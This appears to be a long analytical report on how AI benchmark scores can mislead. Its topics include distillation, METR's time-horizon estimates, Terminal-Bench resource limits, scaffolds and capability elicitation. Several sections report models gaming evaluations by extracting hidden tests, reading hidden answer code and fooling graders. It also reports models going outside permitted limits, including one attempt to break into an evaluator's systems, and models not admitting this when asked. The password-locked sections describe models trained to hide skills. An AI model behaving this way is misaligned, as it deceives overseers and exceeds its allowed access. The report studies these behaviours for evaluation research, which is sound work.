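A day after the memorandum, *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) gave a counterexample. Z.ai's GLM 5.1, which Lebovic describes as allegedly distilled from Claude Opus 4.6, had beaten Opus 4.6 on many public benchmarks. It also beat Opus 4.6 on ten private security scenarios, which Lebovic ran with budgets of 5 million and 25 million tokens. The scenarios were based on flaws that had never been made public, so neither model could have memorized the answers, and copying Claude's benchmark habits wouldn't have been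 enough to solve the scenarios.

Ten scenarios are so few that, if two models were equally good and no scenario ended in a tie, one of them would still win at least eight about 11% of the time. A model can also do badly on security work because it declines to help, so the ranking may partly reflect the two models' safety training.

Larger tests suggest that GLM 5.1's win overstates its ability. CAISI rated its successor, GLM-5.2, released in June, similar to Opus 4.6 at security work. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that Britain's AI Security Institute also found the two similar on 70 short tasks. The institute found a larger gap between open and closed models in its long simulated attacks, but treats that evidence as weaker because it has fewer of these simulations. If GLM-5.2 only matched Opus 4.6, GLM 5.1 was probably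 not much better than Opus 4.6 in general.

Still, a model that roughly equals its teacher on unpublished tasks doesn't fit the memorandum's description well. Lebovic thinks the White House's description was accurate until a few months earlier, and results on the same ten scenarios support this. Alibaba's large Qwen 3.5 model did very badly on them despite good public scores, while the newer Qwen 3.6 Plus regularly beat Opus 4.6. Lebovic doesn't claim that GLM 5.1 equals Opus 4.6 at everything, and notes that Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 both beat GLM 5.1 on the ten scenarios. Because the memorandum refers to "full performance", it could still be right about a student that beats its teacher at security but does worse in other areas. GLM-5.2, for example, scored 18 points below Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

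A student model can in principle surpass its teacher, because it also has its own original training and reinforcement learning, and often several teachers. Lambert cites a Claude Sonnet model that was for a time ahead of Anthropic's larger Opus, and attributes this largely to good distillation from unfinished versions of Opus.

The comparison also depends on whether Z.ai distilled GLM 5.1 from Opus 4.6. The exchanges Anthropic has counted for Z.ai date from June and July 2026, months after GLM 5.1 came out. They show that Z.ai was later willing to use Claude this way, but they can't have contributed to GLM 5.1.

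### Measuring what the teacher's data added

Outsiders can see the number of exchanges and the finished model, but they don't know which exchanges the company kept, what else it trained on, or how the model would have turned out without the exchanges. Even the company may find it hard to trace how much the teacher model contributed. *The distillation panic* gives the example of a developer who uses GPT's outputs to train a small model that turns PDF files into clean text. The small model then processes a huge number of documents, and the developer trains a new model on the result. It isn't clear whether that last model should be called distilled from GPT.

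Comparing companies doesn't help much either. Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, observes that DeepSeek had by far the fewest exchanges in Anthropic's February report but makes some of China's most powerful models. This is a fair reason to doubt that Claude's data was decisive for DeepSeek, but the three companies differ in many other ways, and the comparison covers only the use that Anthropic detected. The 12.1 million exchanges from July don't refute Sokhansanj's point, because DeepSeek had released V4 in April.

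A sudden loss of access to Claude's outputs might be more informative. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic's early estimate in October was that its new safeguards had cut the data distillers could harvest by 90% to 99%. If Chinese models kept improving at the same rate for a year afterwards, Claude's data would look less important. A slowdown would be harder to interpret, because the US also tightened its limits on chip sales to China in November. Companies could also use stored data for a while or switch to another teacher model.

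A controlled experiment would avoid these problems. Researchers would take one base model and train two copies with equal computation and the same prompts. One copy would learn from Claude's answers, with Anthropic's permission, and the other from answers by the developer's own earlier model. Both would then go through the same reinforcement learning and take the same withheld tests. Studies of small students have used matched pairs like this, but the open question is about large models that are already strong. The scores in this table are invented:

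| Answers used in training | Withheld test, before reinforcement learning | Withheld test, after | Public benchmark, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own model | 40% | 59% | 70% |
| Claude | 50% | 61% | 82% |

Here Claude's answers raise the model's score on the withheld test by ten points at first but by only two after reinforcement learning, so they mostly gave the model a head start. They also raise the final public score by 12 points. That pattern would support the White House. If both final scores had risen by 12 points, the student would have learned something that applies beyond the benchmark.

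Replacing Claude's answers with ones from the developer's own model measures how much an outside teacher adds, while replacing them with ones from a strong open-weight model measures how much Claude adds over a teacher that anyone can download. The second comparison matters more to a government deciding whether to restrict access to Claude. The researchers would also have to repeat the training several times, because a two-point difference between single runs could easily be due to chance.

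Anthropic says its own research found that distillation brings significant gains in agentic work, coding and reasoning with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, and that the gains extend to subjects the exchanges barely touch. If so, models trained on this data learn much more than benchmark habits. But Anthropic has campaigned for tighter controls on China, and its report includes neither the scores nor the design of the experiments. Sokhansanj suggests that CAISI study how much distillation contributes before Congress writes new restrictions. CAISI could do this with an open-weight base model and PortBench, a withheld test it already has.

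## GPT-5.6 Sol: a score that depends on how cheating is counted

Withholding a test keeps its answers out of a model's training data, but an agent with tools can still find an answer during the test or fool the program that grades it. METR ran into this problem in June 2026, when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The score was about 11 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the runs in which the model cheated.

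### How METR turns results into hours

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that METR expects the model to complete half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as quickly as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, so a task that took one person two hours and another eight counts as a four-hour task. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or the times from its own quality checks.

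The model attempts each task six times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

probability of success = σ(β (log h − log t))

t is the length of the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly the probability of success falls as tasks get longer. As in the Epoch Capabilities Index, σ is the logistic function, so the probability is 50% when t equals h.

The two hours in a two-hour horizon is the time the tasks take people, and agents are usually several times faster on the tasks they solve. The even chance of success at that length is an average, so a model's chance on a particular two-hour task can be much higher or lower. When GPT-5 had a horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes, it always solved about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, never solved another third, and solved the rest some of the time.

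### One model, three horizons

In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting a bug in the test environment or using a strategy the task forbids. GPT-5.6 Sol did this more often than any other public model METR had tested in its ReAct scaffold. In some runs it extracted information about hidden tests, and in one task it accessed hidden code containing the expected answer.

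| How METR treats the cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | over 270 hours | none given |

Suppose a model attempts one task six times, succeeding honestly twice, failing honestly once and cheating three times. Its success rate is 33% if cheating counts as failure and 83% if it counts as success. These are the lowest and highest rates it could have had without cheating, since it might have succeeded in none, some or all of those three runs. Discarding them gives 67%, which assumes that the model would have done as well in them as in the others. That is doubtful if models cheat mostly when they are stuck.

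Discarding the runs also left METR with no data for several of its most useful long tasks. This is why the interval for the middle figure extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

The choice of rule changes the model's rank as well as its score. Under METR's usual rule, GPT-5.6 Sol scores 11.3 hours, which Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6. That is behind Claude Mythos Preview, which had earlier reached at least 16 hours. Under the other two rules, GPT-5.6 Sol is apparently far ahead of Mythos Preview.

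METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. OpenAI had to approve METR's text before publication, but METR says this review didn't change its conclusions.

### Why a few long tasks move the estimate so far

METR's set has 228 tasks, but The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* notes that only five take people 16 hours or more. If a model solves nearly all the shorter tasks, its time horizon depends heavily on those five.

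Suppose a model solves 80% of one-hour tasks, and the only other tasks are five that take people 16 hours. With six attempts at each, it makes 30 attempts at the long tasks. A logistic curve through the two success rates gives these horizons:

| Successes on the 16-hour tasks | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| 12 of 30 | 8.5 hours |
| 15 of 30 | 16 hours |
| 18 of 30 | 50 hours |
| 21 of 30 | about 1,250 hours |

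In this example, six more successes, the number of attempts at a single task, raise the horizon from 8.5 hours to 50. The curve becomes flatter and its far end rises, so it crosses 50% at a much longer task length. Beyond 16 hours, the horizon is an extrapolation to tasks that nobody has tested, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task set. *How to game the METR plot* made a similar point about an earlier task set, in which 14 tasks covered the range that mattered and one or two more successes could lengthen a horizon considerably.

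The human times are uncertain too. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that 31 tasks take eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of these and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the horizons with this uncertainty included. An error as large as the typical difference between two people's times would move every horizon by a factor of 2.3. But the horizons' doubling time, which measures the rate of progress, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

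The logistic curve assumes that the difficulty of tasks for AI rises steadily with the logarithm of the time they take humans. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this on the 228 tasks and found that difficulty barely rises between two and 30 minutes. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The assumption held up fairly well outside that range, so it probably isn't the main problem with GPT-5.6 Sol's score. How cheating is counted changes the score at least 24-fold, far more than any of these problems does.

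### How often models cheat

In late 2025, CAISI searched its own records for cheating. Hamin and Edelman, who wrote up the results, say a model cheats on an evaluation if it exploits a mismatch between what a task should measure and how the task works, so that its success is no longer good evidence of the intended skill. Under this definition, a model can cheat without breaking any stated rule.

They describe two kinds. In solution contamination, the model finds information that reveals the solution, such as a published walkthrough. This happens during the test, so it can affect even a task written after the model's training ended. In grader gaming, the model exploits a weakness in the automatic scoring to get credit for work that doesn't fulfill the task's purpose. The narrow tests in SWE-bench Verified cause the opposite error by rejecting good work.

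| Benchmark | What the models did | Kind of cheating | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | Solution contamination | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up a later version of the code | Solution contamination | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled a check or wrote code to suit the tests | Grader gaming | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (known software flaws) | Crashed a server without using the intended flaw | Grader gaming | 4.8% |

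The last column shows the share of logs in which a model solved the task by cheating. These figures are lower bounds, because CAISI's review may have missed some cases.

An average over several models can also hide a larger effect on one of them. CAISI found that only one of five models, o4-mini, gamed the grader on SWE-bench Verified, and it did so on five of 498 tasks. That is 1% of its runs, enough to change its place among closely matched models. On CVE-Bench, several models found loopholes in the same few tasks, so the 4.8% reflects the design of those tasks as much as the models' behaviour.

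Failed attempts to cheat were much more common. All 14 models that CAISI checked for guessing on Cybench guessed at least once, and some guessed in most of their attempts at the tasks, but no guess was right. Models also edited the tests on SWE-bench Verified, which had no effect because the benchmark restores the tests before grading.

In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of attempted cheating by five newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Each model had to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string of characters, within stated limits. The study reports that all five sometimes went outside those limits by searching the internet for solutions, attacking systems that weren't the target, or probing the evaluation software for the answer. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety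 institute tried to cheat* puts GPT-5.4's rate of attempted cheating at 14.1%. That can't be compared directly with CAISI's figures, which count only successful cheating.

More capable models didn't cheat consistently more or less often than weaker ones, and AISI thinks how often a model cheats depends a good deal on the details of its training. In one case, a setup error had made the task impossible. The model kept trying, and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems. This set off a security alert but did no damage.

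AISI also asked the models afterwards whether they had done anything suspicious. They didn't reliably admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning was of limited help because it often didn't mention the cheating. In some runs, a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead.

### Running the disputed questions again

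Anthropic had a similar problem with BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. After improving its method for detecting unintended solutions, Anthropic found 11 more among Claude Opus 4.6's answers in a test where several agents worked together. When it blocked the leaked material and reran those questions, the model got eight right, which lowered its score from 86.81% to 86.57%.

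Anthropic did the same for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which got five of its 11 flagged questions right the second time. Its score fell from 82.62% to 82.07%. In the single-agent tests, Anthropic simply marked the newly flagged answers wrong, so Opus 4.6 lost three answers and Sonnet 4.6 lost nine.

Across the two reruns, the models could answer 13 of the 22 questions without the leaks, so counting all 22 as failures would have understated their ability and counting them all as successes would have overstated it. A rerun is better evidence than any rule for counting the original runs, if the evaluator has found and closed every leak. Rerunning METR's longest tasks is harder, because each run takes far more work and the model may find a different loophole the second time.

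### Whether an exploit is evidence of capability

Some exploits take skill. Extracting a hidden test from a restricted environment is itself a security problem, and a company deciding how much access to give an agent would want to know that it can do this. Other exploits take very little skill, as when GPT-4o, an older model in CAISI's logs, passed a CVE-Bench task by flooding the server with data until it stopped responding, instead of exploiting the particular flaw it was assigned.

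Even a skilful exploit is a poor basis for a time horizon, because METR timed people doing the actual work. If a program takes a person 20 hours to write, a model that finds the expected output in a hidden file has not done a 20-hour task. To put the exploit on the same scale, METR would have to time people looking for the file. With the figure of over 270 hours, the model gets credit for work it skipped. The figure is also misleading for customers, because their bugs don't come with a hidden answer.

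The usual rule has a weakness too, since a model that cheated on a task might have been able to do it without cheating. The 11.3 hours is a reasonable estimate of the length of task the model will complete as instructed, but the model could be capable of longer tasks. Its ability could also be lower than the estimate if METR's reviewers missed some of the cheating.

Some of the difference between models may be due to how they interpret the instructions. METR says the wording of the task and the prompt can affect how often a model cheats. If one model treats an unstated limit as binding and another doesn't, their scores will differ even if they are equally good at programming.

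### Finding and preventing cheating

CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends reviewing agents' trajectories. People can't read all of them, so CAISI uses several language models to check each one, and people then verify the cases the models flag. The models made fewer mistakes when CAISI gave them the intended solution and examples of what did and didn't count as cheating. METR also combines automated searches with human review, and its whole process for one model usually takes at least one or two weeks.

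Reviewers can catch cheating only if it is visible in the record. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated fairly openly, but METR warns that a later model with fewer detected violations might just have learned to hide them better.

Clearer rules can prevent some of these disputes. CAISI used to tell models taking CVE-Bench not to look up any additional information about a flaw, although a human researcher would normally download the affected program and read its code. The new rules allow this but forbid looking up analyses of the flaw or ready-made attacks. Under these rules, causing the required effect without exploiting the flaw counts as failure. CAISI recommends enforcing such rules in scoring, since otherwise a model can raise its score by ignoring them.

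Evaluators can also close the loopholes. CAISI now runs its coding tests without internet access. In its hacking tests, it still lets agents install software and visit approved sites, because people doing this work use the internet for legitimate reasons and a complete ban could make a model look weaker than it is. Other fixes include removing later versions of the code from the test environment and adding hidden checks. Evaluators also need to publish these settings. The documentation for SWE-bench Verified didn't specify whether to allow internet access, and CAISI, which had allowed it, learned from other evaluators' published trajectories that they had not.

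A stronger model may find new loopholes after the known ones are closed. In January 2026 METR had revised or removed a number of tasks, some because they were easy to exploit, and GPT-5.6 Sol still found ways to cheat five months later. Reporting the score under each rule for counting cheating, as METR did, at least shows readers how much the score depends on the rule. The choice of rule would make no difference to the scores of most models in CAISI's SWE-bench logs, but it determines whether GPT-5.6 Sol's score looks ordinary or extraordinary.

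### METR's newer tasks

By September METR was relying less on the old set. That month it judged Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results (METR, 2026). It based this mainly on information from Anthropic and on one optimisation task, which was to speed up the training of a small language model.

METR then published a wider update in November. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that public models are quickly getting better at skills relevant to AI research, and that these skills are becoming harder to measure. The update adds tasks that should take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). With more long tasks, a few disputed runs should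 move the estimate less than they did for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a program that checks answers can have loopholes, so evaluators will still have to review the runs and decide how to count cheating.

The update also includes open-ended work that is harder to score automatically. Newsroom America describes a task in which models designed new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and didn't consider any of them useful. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

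When people do the scoring, a model has no grading program to exploit. It could still get a high score for work that only looks good, as the small imitation models of 2023 did with crowd workers, though METR's researchers know the subject much better than those workers did. Human scoring is also slow, which limits how many attempts METR can judge and therefore how precise the results can be.

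## Terminal-Bench: test conditions and the search for a model's best performance

Terminal-Bench tests agents on command-line jobs, such as compiling a program or fitting a statistical model. An agent can make an honest attempt at a task and still fail because the test machine runs out of memory. Epoch AI describes each task as a folder containing an instruction, a test script and a Docker environment, an isolated container that works like a small computer inside a larger one. The agent can install software and run any program in the container, so its score depends partly on how much memory, processing power and time the evaluator allows.

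### One Claude model under six resource limits

In early 2026, Anthropic's own Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the official leaderboard, and container crashes were causing as many as 6% of tasks to fail. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* attributes the mismatch to how the company's system enforced the benchmark's limits.

Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. A container has one setting for the amount the system guarantees and another for the limit at which the system shuts the container down. Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount, so a momentary spike in memory use could end a run. The leaderboard's hosting provider let containers temporarily exceed that amount.

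To measure the effect, Anthropic ran one Claude model in one scaffold on the same tasks under six limits, from strict enforcement to none at all. It gives error rates for three of them:

| Limit | Tasks lost to infrastructure errors | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| The recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | baseline |
| Three times the recommended amount | 2.1% | within noise (p = 0.40) |
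| No limit | 0.5% | +6 points (p < 0.01) |

Raising resources to about three times the recommended amount mostly prevented crashes. The score hardly moved, because most of the agents that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that, errors fell by another 1.6 points, but the score rose by almost four. Even if every run saved from an error had succeeded, that would explain less than half of the rise. The rest probably came from approaches that only work on a bigger machine, so the extra resources had made the tasks easier.

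In the task bn-fit-modify, for example, the agent has to fit a Bayesian network, a kind of statistical model. Some models start by installing several large data-science packages. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves using Python's standard library, which needs far less memory. Both approaches can succeed under a generous limit, but a tight one favours the second.

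The effect went in the same direction for other Claude models, though its size varied. Anthropic hasn't tested other companies' models rigorously. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where five times the memory raised the score by 1.54 points in a test of 227 problems with ten attempts each. Anthropic advises readers to be sceptical of leaderboard gaps below three points unless the setups are documented and match.

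### Running out of time

Time limits can affect scores more than memory does. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that more than half of all failed attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 ran out of time. At the standard limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own basic scaffold. When agents were allowed up to 32 times as long, that gap closed, and the gap for GPT-5.4 mini fell from 30 points to five. Codex had mainly made the models faster, which is useful, but the original scores made it look as if they could solve far more tasks in Codex.

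Small open models such as Qwen 3.5 9B solved more tasks as their time budgets grew, then levelled off well below the stronger models. With more time, most of the models tested rarely timed out, so their remaining failures are better evidence of what they can't do.

A limit on tokens can also change how models rank. GLM 5.1 solved a large share of the tasks under much lower token limits than the other models Buchanan and colleagues compared, while GPT-5.4 needed many more tokens to solve a similar share. But GLM 5.1 ran in Claude Code and the others in Terminus-2, so the scaffold may explain some of the difference. Vats and Golev, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three scaffolds on 50 tasks from a related benchmark, Terminal-Bench Pro. The number of tokens used per solved task differed by up to 40 times, although each model's success rate differed by no more than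 eight points between scaffolds.

Test conditions can change even when nobody edits the tasks. Of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, 28 needed repairs, and 12 of those had broken since release because a software package or website they relied on had changed. After the repairs, some agents' scores changed by up to 12 points and some ranks by up to three places, though the overall order stayed much the same.

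Terminal-Bench's maintainers have since used Anthropic's method to set the limits for version 4.0. They ran the tasks with far more resources than needed, then chose settings that didn't affect the scores. Every task now has an eight-hour limit, which leading models rarely or never reach. Claude Sonnet 5 still sometimes hit its limits in their tests. It used 21.6 billion tokens in its leaderboard run, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5. The maintainers hadn't switched on a setting that allows longer outputs.

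### How much of a score belongs to the scaffold

Scaffolds differ in features as well as speed. *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol et al., 2026) examines the source code of 11 scaffolds. The simplest, mini-swe-agent, gives the model one tool and an unedited history of everything it has done, while Claude Code has 43 tools. Larger scaffolds may also summarise old messages, restrict the agent's actions or start helper agents.

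In *Model or Scaffold?*, Bulut (2026) used item response theory to estimate how much of the variation in agents' ability comes from the model, the scaffold and the particular pairing of the two. On 166 public runs of SWE-bench Verified, the shares were 53%, 38% and 9%. But 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one scaffold, so the effects of model and scaffold are hard to separate. In the 35 runs where models and scaffolds overlapped properly, the shares were 81%, 14% and 5%. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, they were 88%, 8% and 4%.

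These figures understate how much the scaffold matters to someone choosing between two current models. The SWE-bench runs go back to October 2023, so the models range from very weak to very strong, which inflates the model's share. The estimate is also imprecise: the interval for the scaffold's share in the 35 runs is 2% to 39%. Results can also depend on the particular pairing of model and scaffold. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got its best result, 53%, with the software company EPAM's agent, but GPT-4o got only 26% with that agent, compared with 38% or 39% with two other scaffolds.

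Adding components to a scaffold doesn't reliably improve performance. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) tested combinations of common components and found that using all of them never beat the best smaller selection. One task needed a single component and another needed three. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the full set did 32% worse than the best selection, but with Claude Haiku the difference almost disappeared.

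*ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared five scaffolds that all ran GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The best scaffold solved 147 issues, but 184 were solved by at least one scaffold, and only 52 by all five. An evaluator who used just the best scaffold would have missed 37 issues that the same model could fix. Not all of those 37 are due to the variety of scaffolds, because five attempts in one scaffold would also have solved more issues than one attempt did. A fair test of variety would compare the 184 with the number solved in five attempts with one scaffold.

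### Luck between runs

An agent's score changes from one run to the next even when nothing else changes. For *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus collected 60,000 trajectories on SWE-bench Verified from three models in two scaffolds. A single-run score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, which is meant to make the model always choose its most likely next word.

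If two models' scores each have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and each model is run once, the difference between the scores has a standard error of about 2.1 points, so a two-point lead is very weak evidence that one model is better. With five runs each, the standard error falls to about 0.95 points, and the same lead starts to be informative.

*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* also recommends reporting pass^k, the chance that all of k attempts succeed, as well as pass@k, the chance that at least one does. For a task that a model solves 60% of the time, pass@3 is 94% and pass^3 is 22%. Pass@k is useful if someone can check the attempts and keep a good one, while pass^k is closer to what a company needs if nobody will check.

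### Claude Opus 5 with two scores

Companies could deal with many of these problems by publishing their setups and running every model the same way, but they often do neither when they announce a model. *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* (Marie, 2026) examines four releases from one week in September 2026. On the software engineering benchmark DeepSWE, Meta reported 75.4% for Muse Spark 1.3, OpenAI reported 74.1% for GPT-6 Astra, Google reported 73.7% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and Anthropic reported 67.4% for Fable 5.1. These scores did not come from a single experiment, so they don't reliably rank the models.

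Most of the comparison tables combined the company's own runs with numbers copied from leaderboards or competitors. This can be reasonable if the test conditions match, but a company may give its new model the latest scaffold, the highest reasoning effort (a setting for how much the model thinks before it acts) and a long search for good settings, then compare its score with an older one that a rival got under less favorable conditions.

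Meta's launch table gave Claude Opus 5 a score of 68.3% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer. Anthropic's and Google's tables gave the same model 75.4%. The agreement between those two doesn't settle the matter, because Google had copied its number from Anthropic. The differences were larger on another benchmark, AutomationBench:

| Model | Anthropic's table | Meta's table |
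|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 26.9% | 50.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.6% | 46.7% |

Opus 5 scores higher than Sol in both tables, by 7.3 points in one and 3.6 in the other. But comparing the Opus score from Anthropic's table with the Sol score from Meta's would put Sol ahead by almost 20 points. Marie attributes gaps this large to differences in the benchmark's version, scaffold, tools, budgets or scoring. Readers can't tell which of these caused the gap without the full setups.

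### A procedure for elicitation

Elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance through prompts, tools, repeated attempts or light training. It matters most in safety testing, where a low score might lead a company to release a model that can do something dangerous. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, says evaluators should look for the performance a motivated bad actor could get with comparable effort. It acknowledges that there is no clear point at which to stop, since a model's result can always be improved.

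When the aim is to compare models, evaluators can at least give each one the same chance:

1. Fix the budget before starting. This covers memory, time, tokens, reasoning effort and attempts, and also the hours and money available for tuning each model's setup. Hao and colleagues note that one automated method of designing scaffolds spent about $500 to produce a single agent, using only 20 sample tasks.

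2. Put the test tasks aside and tune on others of the same kind. Otherwise the prompts and tools will gradually fit the test, even if the model itself never trains on it.

3. Read the failed attempts and sort them by cause. A crashed container, an expired time limit, an unreadable tool call and a wrong solution all score zero, but only the last is good evidence of a lack of ability. Hao and colleagues found that agents on SWE-bench often committed their changes to the project's history before submitting them, so the grader received an empty patch. Adding one check before submission raised the success rate by more than 2%.

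4. Repair the errors of format and setup, within the budget.

5. Freeze the setup, test once on the withheld tasks with the planned number of attempts, and publish the result with the settings. An evaluator who keeps adjusting after seeing the test score will end up selecting lucky runs.

The fourth step often needs different fixes for different models. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, built a simple scaffold at Amazon and adapted it to several model families. GPT models did better when they could edit files in a patch format they were used to. Grok 4.20 had trouble separating line numbers from file text, so the researchers removed the numbers. Claude models worked better when the prompt told them to make at least 50 tool calls, because they checked more and assumed less. Gemini and Grok models given the same prompt often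 made empty calls until they reached 50.

So identical settings aren't always fair. But if every model gets its own elaborate setup, the comparison may measure the evaluator's skill. Gupta and colleagues compromised by using one scaffold with small adjustments for each model family. In 61 of 66 cases, it matched or beat the developer's published score, to within statistical error. Most of those published scores therefore don't seem to depend on a secret scaffold. Other parts of the setup still mattered, because removing Terminal-Bench's time and memory limits raised scores by roughly 5% to 10%.

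### Models with a hidden skill

If a model still fails after a lot of effort to elicit a skill, it may lack the skill, or the evaluator may not have found the right approach. In 2024, researchers studied this problem by building models whose hidden ability they already knew.

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes exhibiting a capability from possessing it. A model exhibits a capability if it gives good answers on typical inputs. It possesses one if some reasonable prompt that doesn't supply the skill itself would bring out good answers. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate French words as a professional would, but it couldn't include a French dictionary.

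Researchers trained models to perform well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the good performance without the password, and compared the results with the models' performance when given the password. On tasks that required long answers, such as programming and mathematics, training on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples. Training on one subject usually recovered performance on others as well.

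When the examples came from a weaker model that was often wrong, the locked models recovered only part of their ability, no matter how many examples they got. Reinforcement learning needed no examples and often worked, but it could fail when the locked model almost never produced a correct answer to reward.

These results could be too optimistic, because a skill that researchers have trained into a model and then hidden may be easier to recover than one hidden by accident. *The Elicitation Game*, presented at the ICML conference in 2025, used a more robust way of hiding skills. Prompts could still recover them on multiple-choice questions, but on a programming task only fine-tuning worked.

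### How little training is enough

Later studies measured how little training was needed. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (NeurIPS 2025) trained only a few randomly chosen parameters of each model. Changing 10 to 100 parameters recovered up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning, and changing thousands to tens of thousands recovered 95%.

If each parameter takes up 16 bits, the 100 parameters in the first result hold 1,600 bits, about as much as 200 characters of plain text. That is too little to contain a course in mathematics, so most of the skill must already have been in the model. The second result is weaker evidence, because its 10,000 parameters could hold about 20,000 characters, enough for a fair number of facts and rules.

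Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose a way to measure how much a model has learned from its training data. They measure the model's surprise at each correct answer in bits. An answer to which it gave a 50% chance costs one bit, and one to which it gave a 1-in-16 chance costs four. The excess description length (EDL) is

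EDL = Σ (cost of example i just before training on it) − n × (average cost of new examples after training)

where n is the number of training examples. The first term adds up the model's surprise as it learns, and the second removes the surprise that would remain anyway.

Suppose two models train on 1,000 examples, and both go from four bits per answer to one. The first needs four bits for each of the first five examples and one bit for each of the others, a total of 1,015. Subtracting 1,000, the total at the final rate of one bit per example, leaves an EDL of 15 bits. The second improves steadily and averages 2.5 bits per example, so its EDL is 2,500 − 1,000, or 1,500 bits. Both models start and finish at the same level, but the second has to absorb about 100 times as much information, while the first probably needs only a hint about what to do.

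The hint may be about format. A model that has to begin every answer with "The answer is" may give those words a low probability at first, but it learns them almost immediately, so they add only briefly to its EDL. Donoway and colleagues therefore recommend counting only the part of the output that contains the answer.

Their examples are simplified mathematical models, but *Bits That Count*, presented at ICML in 2026, tested the idea on several families of language models. Bringing out an existing skill took orders of magnitude less information than teaching a new one to a similar level, and sometimes needed only one example.

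### Revealing a skill or training for the test

An evaluator might fine-tune a model on 200 repairs to find out how well it can fix bugs. If a developer did the same before publishing a SWE-bench score, critics could call it benchmark training. The evaluator and the critics can both be right, because they are judging the score as evidence for different claims. The evaluator wants to know what the model could do after a modest effort by someone else, while a customer reading a leaderboard usually wants to know what it will do as delivered, on work that may not resemble the test.

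The training itself can also do different things, and three tests help to tell them apart:

| Test | Sign that training revealed a skill | Sign of training for the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| How much data did it take? | A few examples bring most of the gain | The score keeps rising over thousands of similar examples |
| Does the gain transfer? | Related tasks improve too | Only the practised kind of task improves |
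| Could the untuned model do it? | It sometimes succeeded in many attempts | It almost never succeeded |

Much of the smallest student's large gain on GSM8K in *Solving Without Stopping* seems to have come from learning to mark a final answer. The student could probably solve many of the problems already, so its training seems to have revealed an existing skill. Shibaev and colleagues' training of models on one Django task at a time looks more like benchmark training, because the models improved on the practised task and mostly got worse at the others.

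Each test can mislead on its own. A small amount of training data is a good sign only if it contains no test answers, since a few copies of a benchmark can raise a score considerably. A gain may also fail to transfer for a harmless reason. If training teaches a model to write one scaffold's tool calls correctly, its existing skill at fixing bugs will show up only in that scaffold. And transfer doesn't prove the skill was there before, because a model can learn something new that is broadly useful.

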